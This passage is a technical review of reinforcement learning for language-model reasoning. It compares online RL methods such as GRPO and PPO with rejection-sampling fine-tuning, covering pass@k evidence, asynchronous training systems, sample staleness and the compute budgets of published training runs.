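In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues found that pass@96 on GSM8K stopped rising early in training, and concluded that their models explored little beyond what they could already produce after SFT. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@96 first rose from 72% to 80% under iterated RFT and to 79% under the best version of PPO. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it rose from 84% to 88% and 85%, respectively. PPO, the online method, therefore solved no more problems within 96 samples than iterated RFT did.

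Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the case on a much wider range of models and tasks. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by online RL, mostly with GRPO, and they ran similar comparisons on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Models trained with stronger recipes, including DAPO, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

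Yue and colleagues also followed one training run over time. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. They suspected that lower output entropy was the cause, so they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still did worse than the base model, so lower entropy explains only part of the drop in pass@256.

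Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model has weaker evidence. They took 16 responses from a trained model to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model gave the responses a high average probability per token. That average can be high even if a response contains a decisive step that the base model would almost never take. In a 2,000-token response, a token with a one-in-a-million probability adds only about 0.007 to the average negative log probability.

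Chaudhry compared GRPO and RFT on his counting problems. The single-attempt figures cover all 300 test problems, and the other columns cover the first 100.

| Model | Single attempts | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| One-round RFT | 51.2–54.4% | 83.0–84.9% | 94.0–96.3% |
| Iterated RFT | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 70.1–77.1% | 87.4–92.7% | 95.7–96.7% |

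GRPO made single attempts far more reliable, but within 64 attempts it solved no more problems than the starting model and about as many as iterated RFT. Its lead over RFT on this test therefore comes from solving the same problems more often. However, the starting model had already solved 98 of the 100 problems, so the test could detect a narrowing of the range of problems a model can solve but almost no expansion.

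*GSM8K* problems are easy enough to cause the same difficulty. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 of them that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, always choosing its most probable token, got wrong before online RL and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each, and its individual attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time, so training had made answers that were already fairly common the most probable ones.

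### Lucky guesses at large k

With a large k, a model can also get credit for problems it can't solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing is right about once in a thousand attempts. Over 256 attempts, it would produce the right answer at least once on about 23% of problems. Models usually guess better than that, because the problem rules out many numbers. A starting model with more varied answers than the trained model will get more problems right by luck, which makes the range of problems the trained model can solve look narrower than it is.

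Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with a pass rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing therefore accounts for a minority of successes on the hardest problems, though on a 30-problem exam one or two problems can reverse a comparison. Guessing is much less likely in programming, where a solution must pass every test, and Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed there too.

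Even without guessing, no value of k cleanly separates possible solutions from impossible ones, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some small probability and would eventually write any solution with enough attempts. Training depends on how many rollouts a success takes, which averages 1 ÷ p at a pass rate of p. RFT can easily find a solution with a pass rate of 1%, but in practice it can't find one with a pass rate of one in a million.

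### Learning from failures preserves reach

The learning rule affects how much of the starting model's ability to find solutions remains after training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight fresh rollouts per problem, and compared learning from successes only, failures only, and both.

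| Learns from | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

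Training on successes alone lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points, while training on failures alone did not lower it. The AIME 2025 results are weak evidence that training expanded the set of problems the model can solve, because the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is two of the exam's 30 problems and the largest gain is three.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern through single tokens. Making a sampled token more likely takes probability from every alternative, including tokens that would have begun other correct solutions. When a token from a wrong response is made less likely, its probability is instead spread over the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. With their loss, the push on a sampled token of probability π is proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Training on failures therefore has little effect on the ordinary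 language that wrong answers also contain.

This mechanism redistributes probability among options the model already favours, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it refines existing knowledge instead of adding new behaviour. It also needs a capable starting model, and the model that collapsed in Samineni and colleagues' failure-only run on Countdown was not one.

Another of their tests shows that RL can recover an ability that a prompt hides. Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it reasons at length, where it scored 94.5% on MATH, and one in which it doesn't. Training the second mode on failures alone raised its score to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training on successes alone, the rule closest to RFT, produced no improvement.

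### Problems the starting model almost never solves

Benchmark averages can hide a model's new ability to solve very hard problems, because they mix a few of these with many easier ones. Several researchers have therefore isolated the problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. These problems are the worst case for GRPO, which skips groups of attempts that are all wrong.

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems and found 147 that it never solved. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 updates. The share of the 147 solved within eight attempts (pass@8) rose from 2.2% to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 updates and then stopped rising. Training on other problems thus brought about a quarter of the 147 within reach, as the argument for online RL predicts, but the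 rest were still unsolved in eight attempts at the end of training.

A model that has failed a problem 64 times may still be able to solve it. A pass@8 of 2.2% corresponds to a pass rate of about 0.28%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would include at least one success about 94% of the time. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports a similar pass rate of 0.7% for fresh attempts at 595 problems that its starting model had failed 64 times each. These are averages, and some problems must have much lower pass rates. Still, RFT could find solutions to a good share of such problems by drawing more samples from the starting model, without any online training.

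The clearest case of expansion involves a task with a far lower pass rate. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts any tape containing a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each.

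GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Scores improved for about 100 updates, then stalled with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Each update used 768 rollouts, so at that rate a complete solution appeared less than once in a dozen updates. After the researchers switched back to the pass/fail reward, the share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set without worked solutions or hints from a stronger model.

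Had that run stopped after 400 updates, online RL would have appeared to add nothing. Short runs may hide expansion elsewhere too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that short training mostly improves formatting, while sustained training adds a modest real gain in reasoning. In ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues argue that long training expands what a model can solve. Sun and colleagues cite its results on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the starting model did poorly. Long training alone isn't enough, however, since Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on and Zhu and Han's unaided run stopped gaining after 400 updates.

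Partial rewards were not enough on a harder *Manufactoria* family, where the share of tests passed rose slightly but no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues tried to replace partial rewards with practice on related puzzles. Practice on matching repeated colour patterns carried over to the target family, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not.

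On ordinary programming problems, where the model already solves some of the training set, partial credit helps much less. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model. Partial credit sped up early learning and slightly improved pass@1, but it lowered pass@k at larger k and didn't help the model solve more training problems overall. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that rewarding the share of tests passed greatly reduces the number of groups that produce no update, but can lower final performance. A program can earn partial credit by handling only the easy cases, which helps training only if it leads towards a full solution.

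### Help from a stronger model

When a problem offers no partial credit, researchers have used a stronger model to produce the first successes. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simulation to illustrate why a few such successes can be enough. Each hard problem in the simulation requires four difficult choices, so a policy that gets each choice right 5% of the time solves the whole problem about six times in a million. GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on hard ones. The guided method reached 99.5% on the hard ones after accepting an average of 7.4 guided solutions per run, even though the guidance was wrong for three of the eight kinds of difficult choice. The simulation is designed so that the same choices recur across problems, which makes it easy to transfer what is learned from one problem to another.

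Zhu and Han tested the idea on real mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a step-by-step solution to each unsolved problem, and the student model saw some of the steps as a hint before writing its own complete solution. With a quarter of the steps, pass@8 rose from 2.2% to 34.0%, and with all of them it rose to 85.4%. During training, each problem has a ceiling on the number of steps shown. Each time the problem comes up, the number shown is drawn at random between zero and that ceiling. If at least half of the rollouts succeed, that number becomes the new ceiling. Failures never raise the ceiling, so the hints gradually disappear.

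They trained on 128 of the unsolved problems and tested on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Pass@256 was 57.8% for the starting model, 60.0% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems, and 70.0% after training with fading hints. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved two more problems than the starting model, and the hinted model solved eleven more. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but guessing affects all three models, and the hinted model also led in average single-attempt accuracy across nine benchmarks (47.3% against 44.3% for GRPO).

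Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a teacher's solutions before each round of RL rather than during it. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit, and then ran GRPO on a selection weighted towards hard problems. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases that the starting models had failed in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

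The starting scores in that study are so low that they cast doubt on the size of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 9.2% on MATH500 at one attempt, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues measured 47.4% for the same model on the same test. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, scored 15.2%. Many responses may have failed because of the prompt, the answer format or a length limit, and training that fixed such failures would look like new reasoning ability. The average change under ordinary GRPO was small, but individual results ranged from a gain of 24.5 points on one model and test to a loss of 18.2 on another.

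### What each reading implies for rejection sampling

If online RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, RFT doesn't lack solutions to learn from. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on competition mathematics and found that pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. The starting model's samples contained correct answers to many more problems than any of the trained models solved reliably. Under this reading, one-round RFT falls behind because it is worse at teaching the model which of its approaches to use, and Chaudhry's results fit that explanation. Weighting hard problems better or learning from failures might then close the gap without online sampling.

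If training can expand what a model solves, the choice of method depends on the pass rate, p, on the target problems. RFT needs about 3 ÷ p rollouts per problem for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a developer can generate that many in bulk when p is 1% or even 0.1%. On the *Manufactoria* puzzles, 12,800 attempts without a success suggest an average pass rate below about 0.02%, so RFT would need more than 12,000 rollouts per puzzle. Sampling from the updated model is valuable there because each small improvement reduces the number of rollouts needed for the next success.

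Iterated RFT can benefit from the same effect once it has some successes. It could also use partial credit, with rising reward thresholds like those of the original ReST. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but they tried adding up to three recent successful solutions to the rollouts whenever a puzzle came up again. The sudden rise in accuracy came earlier, but accuracy then climbed more slowly than with fresh samples alone. They attribute the slower climb to the reused solutions being off-policy.

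Supervised training can also help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before if the solutions come from elsewhere. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, clearly beat its starting model at every k. RFT is therefore limited by where its samples come from, which hints can change, as in STaR's rationalization step. Zhu and Han's supervised baseline was trained on the teacher's own solutions to the 128 problems and raised the nine-benchmark average by 3.0 points, compared with 10.5 for RL with fading hints. They didn't fine-tune on the student's own hinted solutions, so their result doesn't show whether the larger gain required online training.

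## Where the computing time goes in online training

Online RL samples from the updated model, so the machines generating rollouts and the machines training the model often wait for each other. The computing time online RL needs depends on how much of this waiting engineers can remove and how much of the total goes to generating rollouts, which RFT also needs.

### One training step on the hardware

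Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide a step of online RL into four timed phases. The system generates rollouts, scores them, updates the policy and copies the new parameters to the generating machines. If the phases run one after another, the length of a run is

total time = sum over all steps of (generation + scoring + update + copying)

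A change that shortens each step can still lengthen the run if the model then needs more steps to reach the same accuracy.

Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole network. The GPU stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and it generates many rollouts at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU, token throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts up to 128. A GPU generating only a handful of rollouts therefore runs far below its capacity.

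Scoring takes little time when a program only compares two numbers, but longer when the verifier must run code against tests or another language model does the judging. Lu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to check the answers in their offline dataset, which added another GPU workload.

The update computes each rollout's advantage and then uses backpropagation to calculate how each parameter should change. Backpropagation processes all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, but it needs far more memory than generation and so works best in smaller batches. Every generating machine then needs a copy of the new parameters, which is 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

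Published measurements of the share of step time spent on generation vary widely. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shares of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. In their own runs, generation averaged 49% over the first 60 steps, and 58% on a version of the workload with longer reasoning. They attribute their lower figures to shorter responses.

These shares limit the speedup from faster generation. If generation takes 70% of the time, making it instantaneous would make training about 3.3 times as fast. At 49%, training would be only about twice as fast.

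### A worked budget

Suppose, for illustration, that a run needs a million rollouts averaging 10,000 tokens, and that each GPU generates 5,000 tokens a second when fully occupied. The run then needs 10 billion tokens, which take 2 million GPU-seconds, or about 556 GPU-hours.

That total assumes that every GPU always has a full load. If each GPU instead starts 128 rollouts together, each rollout generates about 39 tokens a second. A rollout of average length (10,000 tokens) finishes in a little over four minutes, but one of 32,000 tokens takes nearly 14. If the GPU waits for the longest rollout without refilling the slots that the others leave empty, it uses only 10,000 ÷ 32,000, or about 31%, of its generating capacity, and the 556 GPU-hours become about 1,780. The real loss would be slightly smaller, since the last rollouts speed up a little once the others finish.

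Researchers call the slow rollouts stragglers. In an example from the slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, one two-hour rollout delays a batch of ten-minute ones.

Generating more rollouts between updates of the generating model makes the wait for the last rollout a smaller share of the total time. The table assumes that a new rollout starts as soon as a slot is free, and that the system waits for the last rollout only before it updates the generating model.

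| Rollouts per slot between refreshes | Share of generating capacity used | GPU-hours for the million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1,780 |
| 10 | at least 76% | at most 733 |
| 100 | at least 97% | at most 573 |

If one update uses one rollout per slot, the rows correspond to refreshing every 1, 10 and 100 updates. In this example, refreshing every 10 updates removes most of the waiting, and in several of the experiments on refresh intervals, mathematics training tolerated samples of that age.

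Developers can also limit the wait by capping the length of rollouts, but a rollout that reaches the cap usually counts as wrong. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across a large set of training runs, training typically became unstable once the cap cut off 10% to 15% of rollouts. The researchers reduced the problem by inserting a phrase saying that time was up, after which the model gave a final answer.

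### What offline sampling saves

One-round RFT removes the waiting almost entirely. Its generating software can refill each slot as soon as a rollout ends, a technique called continuous batching, and it has to wait for stragglers only once, at the end of the whole job. Lu and colleagues list further savings:

- No machine has to receive new parameters during sampling.
- Separate machines, including machines of different kinds, can each work through part of the question set at their own pace.
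- Engineers can use ordinary software for generation and for training, without a system to coordinate the two.
- One stored dataset can serve many training runs, an arrangement that Lu and colleagues call "infer once, train many".

Reusing stored rollouts can be the largest saving. Trying ten learning rates with online RL means generating ten sets of rollouts, which takes 5,560 GPU-hours in the worked example. With RFT, the same search takes 556 GPU-hours to generate one set, plus ten training runs on the stored data. Chaudhry's search over RFT settings worked this way. The saving disappears if the developer changes the starting model, because the stored rollouts then come from a different policy.

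Offline sampling still has to generate rollouts, and it can waste more of them than online training because RFT trains only on successes. At a pass rate of 5%, RFT discards 95% of its rollouts, which account for 528 of the 556 GPU-hours. At the same pass rate, GRPO with groups of eight gets no update from about 66% of its groups, wasting about 370 GPU-hours. Both methods can waste less on easier problems.

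Online training can now also have some of the advantages that Lu and colleagues list for offline sampling. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes using continuous batching during online training, and *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes online RL on a mixture of GPU types. Lu and colleagues report no timings for any of these advantages.

### Three large speed-ups and their baselines

Several papers report that a better sampling procedure cuts online training time by 80% or 90%, but much of this reduction is due to the baselines they compare against.

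Huang and colleagues introduced DASH, which generates a large batch of rollouts, then runs backpropagation on small portions of it and sums the gradients before updating the model. It also skips rollouts whose advantage is close to zero. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DASH cut training time on competition mathematics from 38.9 to 6.6 hours and reached 27.2% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for GRPO.

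The baseline generated only eight rollouts at a time, spread over two GPUs, while DASH generated 256. Piché and colleagues' measurements suggest that the baseline's generating GPUs were mostly idle. The larger batch size accounts for nearly all the time saved, since DASH took 6.9 hours without the skipping step. On a programming task with short answers, DASH saved less, cutting the time from 35.3 to 16.5 minutes.

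*RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, includes a stronger comparison. Its method uses every GPU for generation, then every GPU for training, and makes several updates on each large batch. It uses importance weights to correct for the samples becoming outdated as the model changes. The method took 89% less time than a naive version of GRPO that used the same small batch size for generation and training. It also took less time than the fastest of three better-built baselines, by 34% on programming, 32% on formal theorem-proving and 11% on mathematics.

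RAPID's time savings sometimes came with lower accuracy. On the mathematics task, plain policy gradient scored 30.6%, while the RAPID setting that saved 11% of the time scored 29.5%. On theorem-proving, plain policy gradient scored 6.6%, while the setting that saved 32% scored 5.6%. These differences are small, and the theorem-proving test has only 244 problems. Making more updates per batch also didn't always save time. On mathematics, eight updates per batch took longer than four because the model's answers grew longer.

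*RPO* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the rollouts instead. It stores an earlier answer to each question, removes a random number of tokens from the end, and has the current model write a new ending. With endings of up to 800 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated an average of 382 tokens per rollout, compared with 2,690 under GRPO. With endings of up to 300 tokens, the average was 146.

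The table compares the three methods with their baselines.

| Method and model | Baseline | Baseline time | New time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH, 0.5B, mathematics | GRPO generating 8 rollouts at a time | 38.9 h | 6.6 h | 83% |
| RAPID, 0.5B | Naive GRPO with small batches | – | – | 89% |
| RAPID, 0.5B, mathematics | Fastest well-built baseline | 4 h 47 min | 4 h 14 min | 11% |
| RAPID, 0.5B, programming | Fastest well-built baselines | 19.2 min | 12.7 min | 34% |
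| RPO, 1.5B, endings up to 800 tokens | GRPO with one GPU of eight sampling | 77.3 h | 8.4 h | 89% |
| RPO, 7B, endings up to 800 tokens | GRPO with one GPU of eight sampling | 84.5 h | 23.5 h | 72% |
| RPO, 1.5B, endings up to 300 tokens | GRPO | – | – | 92.6% |

In RPO's timing tests, only one of the machine's eight GPUs generated rollouts during training. This makes generation the bottleneck and exaggerates the benefit of shortening it. A developer who assigned more GPUs to generation would save less time, but would still generate fewer tokens.

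Each RPO rollout begins with old text and ends with fresh text, so the model explores new endings more than new approaches. Yi and colleagues found that RPO explored less than GRPO early in training but caught up after four passes over the data. When both methods used the same reward, RPO's average accuracy was 1.6 points lower than GRPO's for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points lower for one with 7 billion. RPO did better than GRPO only with an extra reward for shorter correct answers.

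Comparisons like these are hard to combine because most papers measure either speed or learning, but not both. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods, and only 12 are reported to reduce both the computing time per rollout and the number of rollouts needed.

### Generating and training at the same time

An asynchronous system avoids most of the waiting without giving up fresh samples. The common approach, as Lambert describes it, is to run generation and training continuously on separate GPUs. Piché and colleagues' PipelineRL works as follows:

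1. Each generating GPU always holds a full set of unfinished rollouts. When one ends, the GPU puts it in a queue and starts a new prompt in its place.
2. The training GPUs take a batch of finished rollouts from the queue, update the policy and send out the new parameters.
3. The generating GPUs pause briefly to load the parameters, then continue the same unfinished rollouts with the new policy.

A long rollout no longer delays training, because training uses whichever rollouts have finished. With the third step, an in-flight weight update, one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. If a 32,000-token rollout takes 14 minutes and the policy changes every two minutes, the first tokens are about seven updates old when the rollout ends, and the last are nearly current. A sample's age in updates is its policy lag. The system in *Li²SAO* (2026) records each token's probability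 as the model generates it, so that importance weights can use the probability from the policy version that generated the token.

PipelineRL keeps the old KV cache after an update, so the new policy continues from intermediate results that the old one computed. Piché and colleagues tested whether this matters by switching between saved versions of a model partway through its rollouts. The mixed rollouts stayed close to what the latest version would have generated alone, and recomputing the cache helped only slightly. Rollouts generated entirely by an older version differed more from the latest version's as the lag grew.

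The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using 128 H100 GPUs, 48 for generation and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as an alternating schedule that made 32 updates per batch of samples. The alternating schedule diverged at 64 updates per batch, so 32 was the most it could use.

The researchers partly simulated the baseline by imitating the alternating schedule within PipelineRL's own software and estimating its speed from measurements on fewer machines. They calculated that PipelineRL could be up to 1.57 times as fast at an equal maximum lag, assuming that rollout lengths are spread evenly from one token to the limit. PipelineRL's whole gain came from producing rollouts faster, since it learned no better from a given number of rollouts than alternating schedules with 8 or 16 updates per batch.

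The gain also depends on the workload and the number of GPUs. If all rollouts have the same length, no GPU waits for longer ones to finish, and the alternating schedule works nearly as well. The gain is small with few GPUs, because each already has plenty of rollouts to work on. With very many GPUs, the time to generate the longest rollout becomes the limit.

### How different systems control staleness

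*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also separates generation from training completely. It limits how many new rollouts it starts, so that their lag stays below a chosen maximum. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when new parameters arrive, AReaL interrupts the unfinished rollouts, discards their KV caches and recomputes the caches with the new policy. Its version of PPO treats the policy that generated a token separately from the policy used to limit the size of the update. *Relax* (2026) summarizes AReaL's speed-up as at most 2.77 times.

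Other systems make different trade-offs between speed and freshness:

- *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline* lets each generating machine finish its current small batch before it loads new parameters. No rollout mixes policy versions, and the system never recomputes a cache, but the generating policy can be slightly older.
- The developers of *Motif 3* (2026) update the policy during generation, keep the old caches and discard any rollout more than one update old. If too few fresh rollouts are ready, training waits.
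- *APRIL* (2025) keeps the alternating schedule but uses partial rollouts to reduce the time that stragglers cost.
- *Laminar* (2025) adds a layer of machines that hold the latest parameters, so that generating machines can fetch them at any time without stopping training. It reports up to 5.48 times the throughput of earlier systems, in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs.

A rollout can become stale while the model is generating it or while it waits in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) treats these cases differently. Generating a long rollout spans several updates, but its early text may still be close to what the current policy would write. Waiting in the queue has no benefit. The paper's system discards more rollouts when the queue is full, applies the full penalty for waiting time, and reduces the penalty for generation time when the policy has hardly changed on the early text.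 On mathematics tasks, it scored better than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the speed advantage.

Discarding stale rollouts can change the training data, because long rollouts are the most likely to be stale. In *DORA* (2026), rollouts that were one update old had a median length of 1,495 tokens and a pass rate of 55.6%, against 1,015 tokens and 58.9% for fresh ones. Among problems of similar difficulty, the difference in pass rate fell below 0.6 points. Stale rollouts failed more often because hard problems take longer to answer. A rule that drops everything older than one update could therefore remove a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

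*DORA* presents this as evidence that limited staleness causes almost no loss of quality. But the comparison measures only whether the rollouts were correct, not whether training on them improves the policy as much as training on fresh ones, which the experiments on refresh intervals did test.

### Asynchronous training against batch-wise training

Khatri and colleagues compared PipelineRL with a batch-wise schedule in which one version of the policy generates the rollouts for up to eight updates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. In their version of PipelineRL, training pauses if it gets eight updates ahead of the generating policy.

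A curve fitted to each run's pass rate against computing time gave estimates of the run's efficiency and its ceiling, the pass rate it would approach with unlimited computing time. PipelineRL was much more efficient and reached its ceiling sooner, because its GPUs spent less time idle. Maximum lags of four and eight updates worked equally well.

The paper is less consistent about the ceiling. According to its main text, the two schedules have similar ceilings, but according to an appendix, PipelineRL also raises the ceiling because its samples stay closer to the current policy. A later experiment supports the main text. When the researchers used the batch-wise schedule in their final training recipe, the ceiling stayed within their error margin of 0.02 and mainly the efficiency changed. The evidence that asynchronous training saves time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it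 produces a better final model.

Both schedules in this comparison are online. Neither result shows how far one-round RFT would get with the same GPU-hours.

### When generation and training software disagree

Generation and training usually run in separate programs, each optimised for its own job. The two programs round numbers and order calculations differently, so they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. This distorts the importance ratio, which is one program's probability divided by the other's.

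The errors compound over long rollouts, just as the changes in an ageing policy do. If each token's ratio is randomly off by about 1%, about 2.7 weighted rollouts of 10,000 tokens provide as much information as one correctly sampled rollout. The single-token ratios in PPO and GRPO avoid the compounding but still contain the error.

Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's output layer, which produces the token probabilities, with 32-bit numbers in both programs. In their early experiments, this raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 error margin. Many of those runs became unstable before reaching their ceilings, so these values are extrapolations.

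Removing the fix from the final recipe made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the recipe's loss tolerates errors in the ratio better than GRPO's does. The fix still helped a larger model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. It reportedly helps most with losses like those of GRPO and DAPO. A team using those losses without the fix could lose much of the benefit of online RL to rounding errors and wrongly blame the learning rule.

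RFT avoids the problem because it uses no importance weights. Lu and colleagues also trained without importance weights but still chose a 16-bit number format that keeps more digits than the usual one.

### Agents that wait for their environment

Models that use tools spend part of each rollout waiting for work done off the GPU, such as loading a web page or running a program. Each result also adds text that the model has to process before it can continue. Gholipour and colleagues note that tool use makes the length of rollouts even more uneven.

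*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, says that when generation and training take turns, tasks with tools or long texts leave most GPUs idle for much of each batch. Failed attempts can make this worse. In Bai and colleagues' web tasks, they took more than twice as many steps as successful ones, so a system that waits for the whole batch often waits for attempts that will earn no reward.

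*WebGym* (2026) addresses the waiting within rollouts. Its server runs many browser sessions without making them wait for one another after each step or task, which keeps both the GPUs and the CPUs that run the browsers busy. Its speed tests cover only generation, and its training experiments still alternate between generating and training. ROLL Flash, described in *Part II* (2025), combines the two approaches. It runs environments independently, starts spare ones so that a few slow environments don't delay a batch, and limits how far the training policy can get ahead of the one that started each rollout.

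Offline sampling also keeps slow environments from delaying training, but every browser session or program still has to run. Reusing a stored dataset is most valuable for these environments, because each new set of rollouts takes environment time as well as GPU time.

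## What published training runs show about cost and returns

The controlled comparisons of online RL and RFT mostly used small models and modest budgets. Developers who release models spend far more, and some publish how they divided computing time among training stages.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek published the first detailed account of a large RL run. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using online RL and no SFT. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run used 512 H800 GPUs (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining the base model, so RL added a little under 4% to the pretraining compute. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

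The run made 10,400 updates with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. It used an average of 69 GPU-seconds per rollout, including training. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so most updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model.

DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, took another 41,000 GPU-hours of RL, plus 5,000 to generate data for supervised training. The total for both models was 147,000 GPU-hours, which Lambert estimates was about 5% of the developer's overall compute. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, a year before RL on this scale became common, used only 5,000 GPU-hours.

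*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the main pretraining of its open 32-billion-parameter model ran for 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. The final RL runs for the first reasoning version took around five days. The developers then continued their best RL run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, nearly 12% as many as the main pretraining.

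Smaller projects from 2026 divide their compute very differently. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapt an existing model to particular languages. *ANCORA* (2026) describes self-play training, in which a model generates tasks, attempts them and learns from a verifier. The table compares the compute for online training with the compute for the other stages that each developer lists.

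| Model | Online RL or self-play, GPU-hours | Other training, GPU-hours | Online share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 | 2,664,000 (pretraining) | 4% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, RL extension only | 113,000 | 977,000 (main pretraining) | 10% |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 763 | 52,300 (continued pretraining and SFT) | 1% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 1,697 | 327 (continued pretraining, SFT and preference training) | 84% |
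| *ANCORA* | 290 | 10 (iterated SFT) | 97% |

The GPUs differ from row to row, so the shares are more comparable than the hours. RL's share of training ranges from 1% to 97%, with no typical value, mainly because the last three projects started from a model that another developer had pretrained. The Indic project still used about 35,000 GPU-hours for further pretraining and released a checkpoint after only 40 RL updates, while the Cantonese project did little further pretraining and ran hundreds of RL updates.

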